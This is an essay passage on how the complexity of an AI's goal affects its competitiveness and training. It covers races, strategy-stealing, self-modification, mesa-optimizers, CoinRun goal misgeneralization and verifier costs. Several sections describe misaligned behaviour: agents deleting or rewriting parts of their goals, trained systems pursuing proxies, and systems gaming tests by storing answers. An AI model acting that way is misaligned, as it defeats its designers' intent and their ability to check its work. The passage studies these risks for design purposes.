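| 100 rounds | 30% |
| 1,000 rounds | 5% |

The last three rows hold only if luck is independent from round to round. If one project has better staff throughout, a hundred rounds repeat the same luck, and the chance stays at 48%.

The handicap also matters more when there are more competitors, because a project then needs exceptional luck to win. Against one otherwise equal rival, a 5% handicap reduces a project's chance of winning by about 4%. Against nine, it reduces that chance by about 11%, from 10% to 8.9%.

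Christiano combined the model with his other views and put the overall loss at perhaps tenths of a percent. This is less than the model's two percentage points because a close race may never happen. If there were a one-in-ten chance that such a race decided the future, the expected loss would be 0.2 percentage points.

### When a handicap compounds

A 5% loss of efficiency matters more when agents reinvest what they gain. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and the one with the complex goal grows at 95% of the other's rate. By the time the simpler agent's resources have grown a thousandfold, the complex agent's have grown about 700-fold. By the time the simpler agent's have grown a millionfold, the complex agent has about half as much. If the overhead reduced what the complex agent produced from its resources but not how fast they grew, its output would stay at 95% of the other's.

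The difference between Christiano's standard and Yudkowsky's matters here. Suppose the 5% overhead halves each time the agents double in size. The agent with the overhead then loses 5% of the first doubling, 2.5% of the second and so on, for a total of a tenth of one doubling. It always has at least about 93% of its rival's resources, however long they both grow.

A head start can make up for permanently slower growth for a long time. If the slower agent begins with twice the resources, its rival must double its own about 20 times to catch up, which is a millionfold increase. All the available resources may be claimed before then.

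Technology may also have a ceiling, which the slower agent would still reach, but later. It would need about 105 years for research that takes its rival 100. If each then sends out probes at nearly the speed of light from home planets far apart, the five-year delay moves the border between them about 2.5 light years in the rival's favour, which is trivial on the scale of a galaxy. If they share a planet, the delay could be decisive, because the first to finish might prevent the other from launching anything.

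Rivals can also agree not to compete. Suppose competing would use up a fifth of the resources at stake, and the handicapped agent would have a 48% chance of winning the rest. It could expect about 38% of the original resources and its rival about 42%, so both would do better by splitting everything 48 to 52. Each has to trust the other to keep the agreement, but Christiano hoped that even a tiny amount of coordination would avoid the loss.

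### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano later named the idea that goals needn't affect competitiveness. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain board games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

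If the assumption holds, an agent with a complex goal can postpone most of the computation its goal requires. The agent that judges lives would mine the same ore and build the same probes as the paperclip agent, and would work out which lives go best only after securing its resources. Its overhead during the race would therefore be close to zero.

Wei Dai objected that people may fail to copy a strategy because they don't understand it. An AI that respects its users' mistaken preferences could then lose to one that plans freely for its own ends. Christiano replied that users don't have to choose the strategy, because they can ask their AI to acquire influence for them to use later and let it choose the methods. Wei Dai thought Christiano was using a narrow notion of what users want to argue that such an AI was safe, and a broad one to argue that it was competitive.

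Christiano also thought that if people care less than an AI does about the distant future, the AI might gain a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

Postponement also fails when a goal restricts the means an agent may use. In a talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, listed several ways in which good values might be inherently less competitive. An agent with such values may refuse to lie, steal or use a strategy that causes suffering, and it may have to protect fragile human beings. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value also avoids the work of making sure they keep its goals. These handicaps come from what the agent cares about, and would remain even if its utility function took no time to compute.

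The most extreme rivals Carlsmith describes are "locusts", which only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, so even an agent with a very simple goal could lose to locusts. Locusts also wouldn't agree to slow down, because they don't value anything that the waste destroys. A reader replied that there is perhaps an 80% chance that territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value.

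### When an AI serves some goals better than others

A handicap can also arise among the goals of a single person. *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* proposes a way to measure it. Imagine ranking all possible policies by how well they serve a goal $U$, with simple policies counting for more than complex ones. Let $q$ be the smallest fraction for which a random pick from the best $q$ of them does at least as well as a given AI system. The system's optimisation power for that goal is

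$$\mathrm{opt}_U=-\log_2 q$$

A system that does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 of policies has 10 bits of optimisation power, and one that only does as well as a random pick from the top eighth has 3. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces about the same number of bits for every goal that people might want to give an AI. The measure compares a system with other policies for the same goal, so hard goals are not automatically at a disadvantage.

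The worry is that current training methods work better for goals that are easy to measure. For example, a Google chief executive might want the company to make money and also want the world to be in a good state. If his AI does everything he asks but is much better at making money than at improving the world, he may give it increasing power to make money, and his other values would gradually lose influence. Competition from companies with similar systems could force him to do this even if he saw the danger.

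The measure needs a correction when goals differ in description length. If every successful policy has to contain a copy of the goal, a goal that is 1,000 bits longer makes those policies about $2^{1000}$ times rarer, so the system seems to have 1,000 more bits of power just because it stores a longer goal. A commenter recommended correcting for this, and Kosoy's measure of intelligence does so by subtracting the goal's complexity.

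### Deleting part of a goal

Some agents could also deal with overhead by rewriting their own programs. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that an efficiency improvement takes resources once but benefits the agent for the rest of its life, so the agent has a reason to make improvements early. It would want every bit of its storage to contribute to expected utility, and some of the bits that store its utility function might not.

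Because storage takes up resources, Bostrom thinks an agent might delete part of its utility function that will hardly ever affect its decisions. He gives a biological parallel in discussing agents that would be better off with less intelligence. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The parallel is only partial, because Bostrom's agent would give up part of what it wants rather than a tool it no longer needs.

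The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. Let $k$ be the utility the agent gives up by keeping a part of its goal, $p$ the probability that this part will affect a decision, and $L$ the loss if the agent then has to act without it. Deleting is better than keeping if

$$k>pL$$

Suppose the agent that judges lives expects to improve ten million lives, and has a long rule about how to treat intelligent aliens. Keeping the rule takes a little computing power, so the agent improves 100 fewer lives. The chance of meeting aliens is one in a million. If the agent met them without the rule, it would do harm that it now considers as bad as leaving ten million lives unimproved. Deleting the rule therefore has an expected loss of 10 lives, which is less than the 100 lost by keeping it, so the agent does better to delete it. If the harm were as bad as leaving a billion lives unimproved,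 the expected loss would be 1,000 lives and the agent should keep the rule.

The agent could also archive the rule. If keeping an archived copy loses the equivalent of one life and the agent can retrieve it in time, archiving is better than deleting the rule, which loses 10, or keeping it ready, which loses 100. The agent must keep a short instruction to consult the archive if it meets aliens, and it must be able to recognise them. Deletion therefore makes sense mainly when even archiving takes too many resources, or when recognising the relevant cases takes as much computation as applying the rule.

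Deletion is also hard to reverse. If astronomers later found signs of aliens and the chance of meeting them rose to one in ten, the original agent would want its rule back, but the edited agent would have no reason to restore it because it no longer cares how it treats aliens. An agent that is unsure of its estimate of $p$ should allow for this before deleting anything.

### Why agents usually keep their goals

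The usual argument is that a capable agent will protect its final goals. Arbital illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die and knows what the pill does, so he refuses it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become an agent that promotes human welfare, because that agent would make fewer paperclips.

This argument assumes that the agent foresees how a change to its goal would affect its later behaviour, and that it judges the resulting future by its current goal. In a formal model of reinforcement learning, the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's way of valuing actions meets both conditions.

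Suppose an agent designed to make paperclips will make 1,000 of them if it doesn't modify itself. It can press a button that immediately produces one paperclip and replaces its goal with a rule that gives every outcome a score of a million. It would then have no reason to make more paperclips.

| How the agent values the future | Leave the goal alone | Press the button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
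| Foresees the change and uses its present goal | 1,000 | 1 | Keeps its goal |
| Foresees the change and uses whichever goal it will have | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Presses |
| Doesn't foresee any change in its behaviour | 1,000 | 1,001 | Presses |

Bostrom's storage case is compatible with this result. The agent that deletes its rule about aliens foresees what it will do without the rule, and the deletion serves its present goal, which still includes the rule. Similarly, Gandhi would take a pill that made him indifferent to some remote kind of murder if he were sure that it would save many more lives. The two conditions allow an agent to change its goal, but only when the change is better by the standard of its present goal. Such a change also differs from the drift Ngo described, in which compression simplifies a goal as a by-product of learning.

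A bounded agent can meet both conditions and still make a harmful change, because it may predict the change's effects badly. It can easily check that a successor holds an exact copy of its goal by comparing the two files, but checking that a redesigned successor will *act* on the goal is much harder, and probably harder still when the goal is complex.

Rivals give an agent further reasons to change its goals. Bostrom points out that if others can inspect an agent's goals, it may gain by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises, since they can then safely make deals with it. Suppose an agent accepts a series of such changes, each of which cuts the weight it gives to paperclips by 2% but attracts enough deals to increase its resources by 3%. If its rivals don't respond, it makes about 1% more paperclips each time, so each change seems worthwhile. But if they all make similar changes, nobody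 gains an advantage, and after 100 rounds the agent gives paperclips only about 13% of their original weight.

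## What follows for choosing the goals of AI systems

Capable agents tend to protect the goals they start with, so designers have to choose those goals carefully. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a designer should often give an agent with limited computation a goal that differs from the designer's own, because this can lead the agent to do more of what the designer wants.

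### Giving an agent a different goal from one's own

Sorg and colleagues work with reinforcement learning agents. The objective reward $R_E$ measures what the designer wants, while the internal reward $R_I$ is what the agent tries to maximise. If $\theta$ stands for the rest of the design, such as how many steps ahead the agent plans, the designer should choose

$$R_I^*=\arg\max_{R_I}E\left[F_E(h)\mid R_I,\theta,M\right]$$

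where $h$ is the history that results when the agent acts in environment $M$, and $F_E(h)$ is the total or average objective reward over that history. In other words, the designer tries out many internal rewards, watches what the agent does with each, and keeps the one that leads to the most *objective* reward. If the objective reward is itself one of the candidates, the winner can't do worse than it.

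In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small world with three dead-end corridors. Exactly one worm is always present, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square, and it doesn't remember where it has looked.

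The internal reward has two parts. The first rewards the bird for eating. The second gives it $1-1/c$ for each action, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last did the same thing in the same place. The bird gets 0 for repeating an action immediately and 0.9 for repeating it after ten steps. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights and found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something the bird hadn't done recently.

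| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Wants only to eat worms | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Has the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,100 |

The bird that wanted exactly what its designer wanted did far worse than one that moved at random. It probably kept going back to where it had found its first worm, although no new worm would appear there until it had eaten one somewhere else. The second part of the internal reward kept the bird moving between corridors, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

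The best internal reward was more complex than the designer's goal, since it had an extra term and required a record of past actions. So a bounded agent doesn't always do best with the simplest goal. An extra term can help if it takes little time to compute and makes up for planning or memory that the agent lacks.

The advantage disappears when the agent has enough computation. In another version of the experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. At intermediate planning depths the internal reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. The bird never needed more than eight steps to reach a worm, so at a depth of eight or more it could find the best route using the designer's own reward, and no other reward could improve on that. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same is true in general, because an unbounded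 agent can maximise the designer's reward directly.

A designer may therefore have to choose a new goal when the agent gets faster hardware. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead might still waste time wandering if it kept a strong preference for novelty. The right goal also depends on which limit the agent has. In a world with a dark room where the bird couldn't tell its position, the best internal reward discouraged it from entering places where its predictions were poor. With that reward it ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with the designer's reward and 0.0903 under the best policy that avoided the room.

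Some internal rewards also work in settings they were not tuned for. The reward tuned for the dark room worked in a world where a large fan blew the bird backwards. The bird earned 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0335 under the designer's own reward. But finding such a reward can take a lot of computation, because the designer has to simulate the agent with each candidate. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that the exhaustive search in the original work on this problem does not scale, and builds on later methods that adjust the reward gradually.

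### Why animals want food as well as offspring

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues apply the same framework to evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, so reproductive success corresponds to the designer's goal. Yet animals also want food, warmth and sex, and people will give up having more children to get other things they want. Economists have asked why selection didn't produce animals that want only offspring and treat everything else as a means to that end.

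One reason is that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an individual who judged each way of life by the number of children it produced would often make mistakes. Suppose a mother raises three children on each of two diets. Each child has a 60% chance of surviving on the better diet and a 50% chance on the worse one. About a quarter of the time, more children will survive on the worse diet, and another 30% of the time the numbers will be equal. A taste for the better diet avoids this problem, because selection has in effect tested the diet on very many families.

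Robson compares such tastes to the way Deep Blue, IBM's chess program from the 1990s, scored unfinished positions. A designer can set the value of each piece by analysing many complete games. Similarly, an animal with a taste for fat can act on the results of many past lives without working out how fat affects its chances of having grandchildren.

Utilities also save storage. Robson considers an animal that has to choose correctly between any two of $N$ bundles of goods. Storing the right choice for every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ entries, while storing a utility for each bundle takes only $N$. For 100 bundles, that is 4,950 entries compared with 100.

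Robson's argument explains a taste for food better than a desire for status. He thinks it very plausible that the concern with status has a biological origin, but he found no definitive account of it. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects more broadly that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that taking those ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

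Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out when a utility for eating is useful. An animal can eat or decline to eat, and then either succeeds in reproducing or fails. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has a utility of $y$. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which eating really improves the chance of success, and $\delta$ the animal's own estimate of that amount. The animal eats if $y+\delta>0$, and the best value of $y$ satisfies

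$$E[\Delta\mid\delta=-y]=0$$

So the animal should be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average. If its estimates are right at that point, the best $y$ is zero, and an animal that wants only offspring does as well as possible. As with the bird, an agent that understands its world does best with the designer's own goal.

In one of their examples, the animal knows its chance of success if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it declines is always one third, but its estimate is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that wants only offspring succeeds half the time. Setting $y$ to one third, its best value, raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An animal that knew both chances would succeed about 55.6% of the time.

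The utility of an activity therefore corrects the animal's mistakes about the activity rather than measuring its value. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of courtship, which needs no utility of its own if the animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. They also argue that when an animal makes different mistakes in different situations, it can help if an option's utility depends on what else is in sight. That would explain why people find cashews easy to leave in the pantry but hard to resist on the table. Such a utility function is more complex than a desire for offspring, but still far simpler than the knowledge it replaces. For example, people can enjoy carrots without knowing any of the science of nutrition, which would take thousands of pages to summarize.

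*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) describes a division of labour between selection, which has information about what has been good for survival over many generations, and the individual, which knows local facts such as where food is today. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an animal will make the best use of both kinds of information if its utility is its number of offspring plus a separate term for each of its actions. Such an animal would give up some expected offspring for more food.

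That becomes a problem for the designer when circumstances change. Rayo and Robson note that birth rates fell as incomes rose, which they see as evidence that people readily trade expected offspring for other things. An AI system with well-chosen intermediate goals could likewise keep pursuing them after they stopped serving the designer's purpose.

### Whether training favours simple goals

Modern developers mostly don't write a goal into a system. They reward good behaviour in training, and the system might not end up with a goal that matches the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a trained system a mesa-optimizer if it searches for actions that achieve some goal of its own. When the paper came out, the idea was more a prediction about future systems than a description of existing ones.

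A toy model in the paper suggests when training would produce such a system. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. It uses $f(x)$ of these to build a system that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself, and spreads the rest over $N$ situations that each need a different policy. The total for each situation is then

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

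Suppose training provides $P = 1{,}000{,}000$ bits of optimization, and each bit of search takes 1,000 of them to build. Training can either build a search that provides 1,000 bits in every situation or divide its bits among habits for each situation. With ten situations, habits provide 100,000 bits in each, so search isn't worth building. With 10,000 situations, habits provide only 100 bits in each, so search does better. Varied environments therefore favour systems that plan for themselves, and these are the systems that could have goals different from the training reward.

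Training selects systems by their behaviour, so it can't select between goals that lead to the same behaviour. The paper gives the example of a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If the reward depends on the lamp, a system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is to press buttons will both press as often as they can. When several goals fit the training equally well, other pressures can determine which one a system ends up with, and the paper describes two that may favour a simple goal.

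Giving a system a goal that is a good proxy for the training reward can save running time. A system that wants exactly what training rewards has to work out, in each situation, how its actions lead to that reward. With a good proxy, training has already done this work, so the system can spend its time on better plans. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, this child would have to realise that the injury might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can learn the same lesson without that calculation.

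The other pressure favors goals with short descriptions. Many goals fit the training reward well enough, though not perfectly, and some of them are likely to be shorter than the exact goal. Early humans, for example, could see food and feel pain, but they could not learn about DNA from what they observed. A desire to spread their genes would have required a built-in account of what genes are, which would have taken far more space than a dislike of pain.

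These pressures can work against each other, since a long list of proxies may take much less time to apply than a short statement of the exact goal. The paper also suggests that rewarding speed would make training less likely to produce a system that plans for itself, but that if such a system did arise, its goal would be more likely to be a proxy.

Later experiments confirmed that trained agents can pursue the wrong goal competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, as though it had learned to move right.

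*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because of its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the difference is little evidence that it wanted the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) looked at the internal state of a CoinRun agent and concluded that it doesn't seem to represent the coin at all.

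Moving right is simpler than looking for a coin, so these results fit the prediction that training favours simple goals. But they also show that this tendency can be weak. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. Modest variety in training was enough for it to learn the more complex goal. Both goals are very simple, though, and it would be much harder to produce training examples that separate good lives from mere signs of good lives.

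*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on a proxy goal that it never used to train them. Agents that did badly at the true goal in new levels could still do well at the proxy, which suggests that they were following a different goal and weren't just confused. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It found an internal planning process and something like a learned value function, and it presents the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer. The network's preference for short paths is implicit in how it plans, so the time spent scoring paths can't be measured separately.

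Developers often train a modern system in several stages with different rewards, which makes its eventual goal harder to predict. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simple version of this problem by training agents to pursue one object and then another, and examining what they pursue in a new environment.

### The computation needed to score training attempts

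A complex goal can also make a system harder to train. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily one can verify the results. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions that make a task suitable for such training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and they can rank solutions from better to worse.

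A Sudoku puzzle meets most of these conditions, because it takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. A new diet fails them, because it is quick to propose but takes years to test. Judging how well people's lives go seems closer to testing a diet, because people disagree about what makes a life good and many effects of a decision appear only decades later.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. Reading a program to check that it is correct is slow, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check any number of programs quickly. His law is a rule of thumb that he supports mainly with the history of AI benchmarks, and it may partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to measure. He says benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular.

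For work that has no answer key, developers can have another model score each attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria it applies one at a time. That model can also reason at length before giving a score. Suppose, for illustration, that each training attempt takes one minute of processor time and the developer has a million minutes available.

| How the developer scores each attempt | Scoring time | Number of attempts |
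|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | 1 second | 984,000 |
| Rubric with 20 criteria | 40 seconds | 600,000 |
| Long reasoning by a judging model | 5 minutes | 167,000 |
| Automatic test, plus long reasoning for one attempt in 20 | 16 seconds on average | 789,000 |

The slowest method leaves the system with about a sixth as many attempts to learn from. It may still be the best choice if the automatic test is easy to fool. For example, a program that has stored the test answers passes without solving the problem, and more attempts give the system more chances to find such tricks. The mixed method avoids most of the delay but catches a trick only when the judging model reviews that attempt.

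All this computation goes into the training signal, and the trained system doesn't have to repeat it when it acts. A slow and accurate training signal makes a good goal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the system may not learn to pursue what the judging model rewarded, just as the CoinRun agent didn't learn to pursue the coin.

### Four options for a designer

Suppose a designer wants an AI system to choose power stations that make people's lives go well. The designer could give it a simple goal, such as producing as much electricity as possible, and scoring each design would take almost no time. But that goal leaves out everything else that affects people's lives, and a more capable system will find more ways to increase electricity production that make those lives worse. A simple goal is safest when the system can choose only from a short list of designs that people have already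 approved.

Alternatively, the designer could write down the complex goal and have the system compute it in full for every design. The system could then compare far fewer designs, as in the earlier model. It would no longer substitute electricity for welfare, but it would follow any mistake in the written goal as closely as the rest of it. The designer would also have to be able to write the goal down.

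A third option is a proxy with periodic exact checks. In favourable cases, this adds only a few percent to the system's computation. How often to check depends on how much harm a mistake can do. If an ordinary decision takes 1,000 steps and an exact check takes another 9,000, checking one decision in 100 at random adds 9%. But the system will make a given kind of faulty decision about 100 times, on average, before a check finds it. That delay is acceptable for decisions people can undo, such as bus timetables, but not for irreversible ones, such as flooding a valley, so the designer should require an exact check before every irreversible step.

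The designer could also use a short pointer to a complex standard, like Christiano's envelope. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) develop one version of this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their agent treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind, and avoids risks where it is unsure. Their results suggest this can reduce harmful side effects when the written reward is wrong.

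Suppose a designer tells a delivery robot to minimise travel time, after testing it only on grass and gravel. The robot then reaches a frozen pond that would save it five minutes to cross. If it assigns a 10% chance to the designer considering crossing ice as bad as a 100-minute delay, the expected loss is ten minutes, which is more than the time saved, so it should go round. On grass and gravel, all the likely interpretations of the designer's wishes agree, so the robot needs only one score for each route. Near the pond, it may have to score each route under several interpretations. The robot therefore needs the most extra computation in unfamiliar situations, where it is also most likely to make mistakes.

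The pointer must refer to something the agent can't change to suit itself. If an agent wants "whatever is written in the envelope", and this means whatever is written there at the time, it might open the envelope and write an easier goal. The designer can avoid this by pointing to what was written there on a certain date, although the agent still has to find that out accurately.

| Option | Computing cost | Likely error | What the designer must trust |
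|---|---|---|---|
| Simple goal | Very low | Harm to anything the goal leaves out | That the system's choices are narrow enough for the omissions not to matter |
| Complex goal computed in full | High for every option | Mistakes in the written goal, and fewer options compared | The written goal and the detailed forecasts |
| Proxy with periodic exact checks | Low if the proxy is good and checks are rare | Good options that the proxy rejects, and harm between checks | The exact check, and the rule for when to use it |
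| Short pointer to a complex standard | Little storage, but possibly a lot of inference | Misreading the standard, or too much caution | The evidence about the standard, and the agent's way of interpreting it |

A designer can combine these options. The system could rank designs by a proxy, then use a pointer to human judgement for the exact checks, so that a panel of people examines a few final designs. This keeps most of the speed of a simple goal, but the panel's time becomes the limit. If examining one design takes a day, the panel can check about 250 in a working year, so the designer has to choose which decisions the panel should review.

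With any of these options, the designer also has to get the chosen goal into the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests training one component to predict the score and joining it to a planning program the designers write themselves. People can then test the scoring component separately, which they can't easily do if the goal is spread through a trained network. But the scoring component may still misjudge situations unlike those it was trained on, and the system has to plan from scratch for each decision. Designers who face strong competition may prefer a faster system whose goal they can't inspect.
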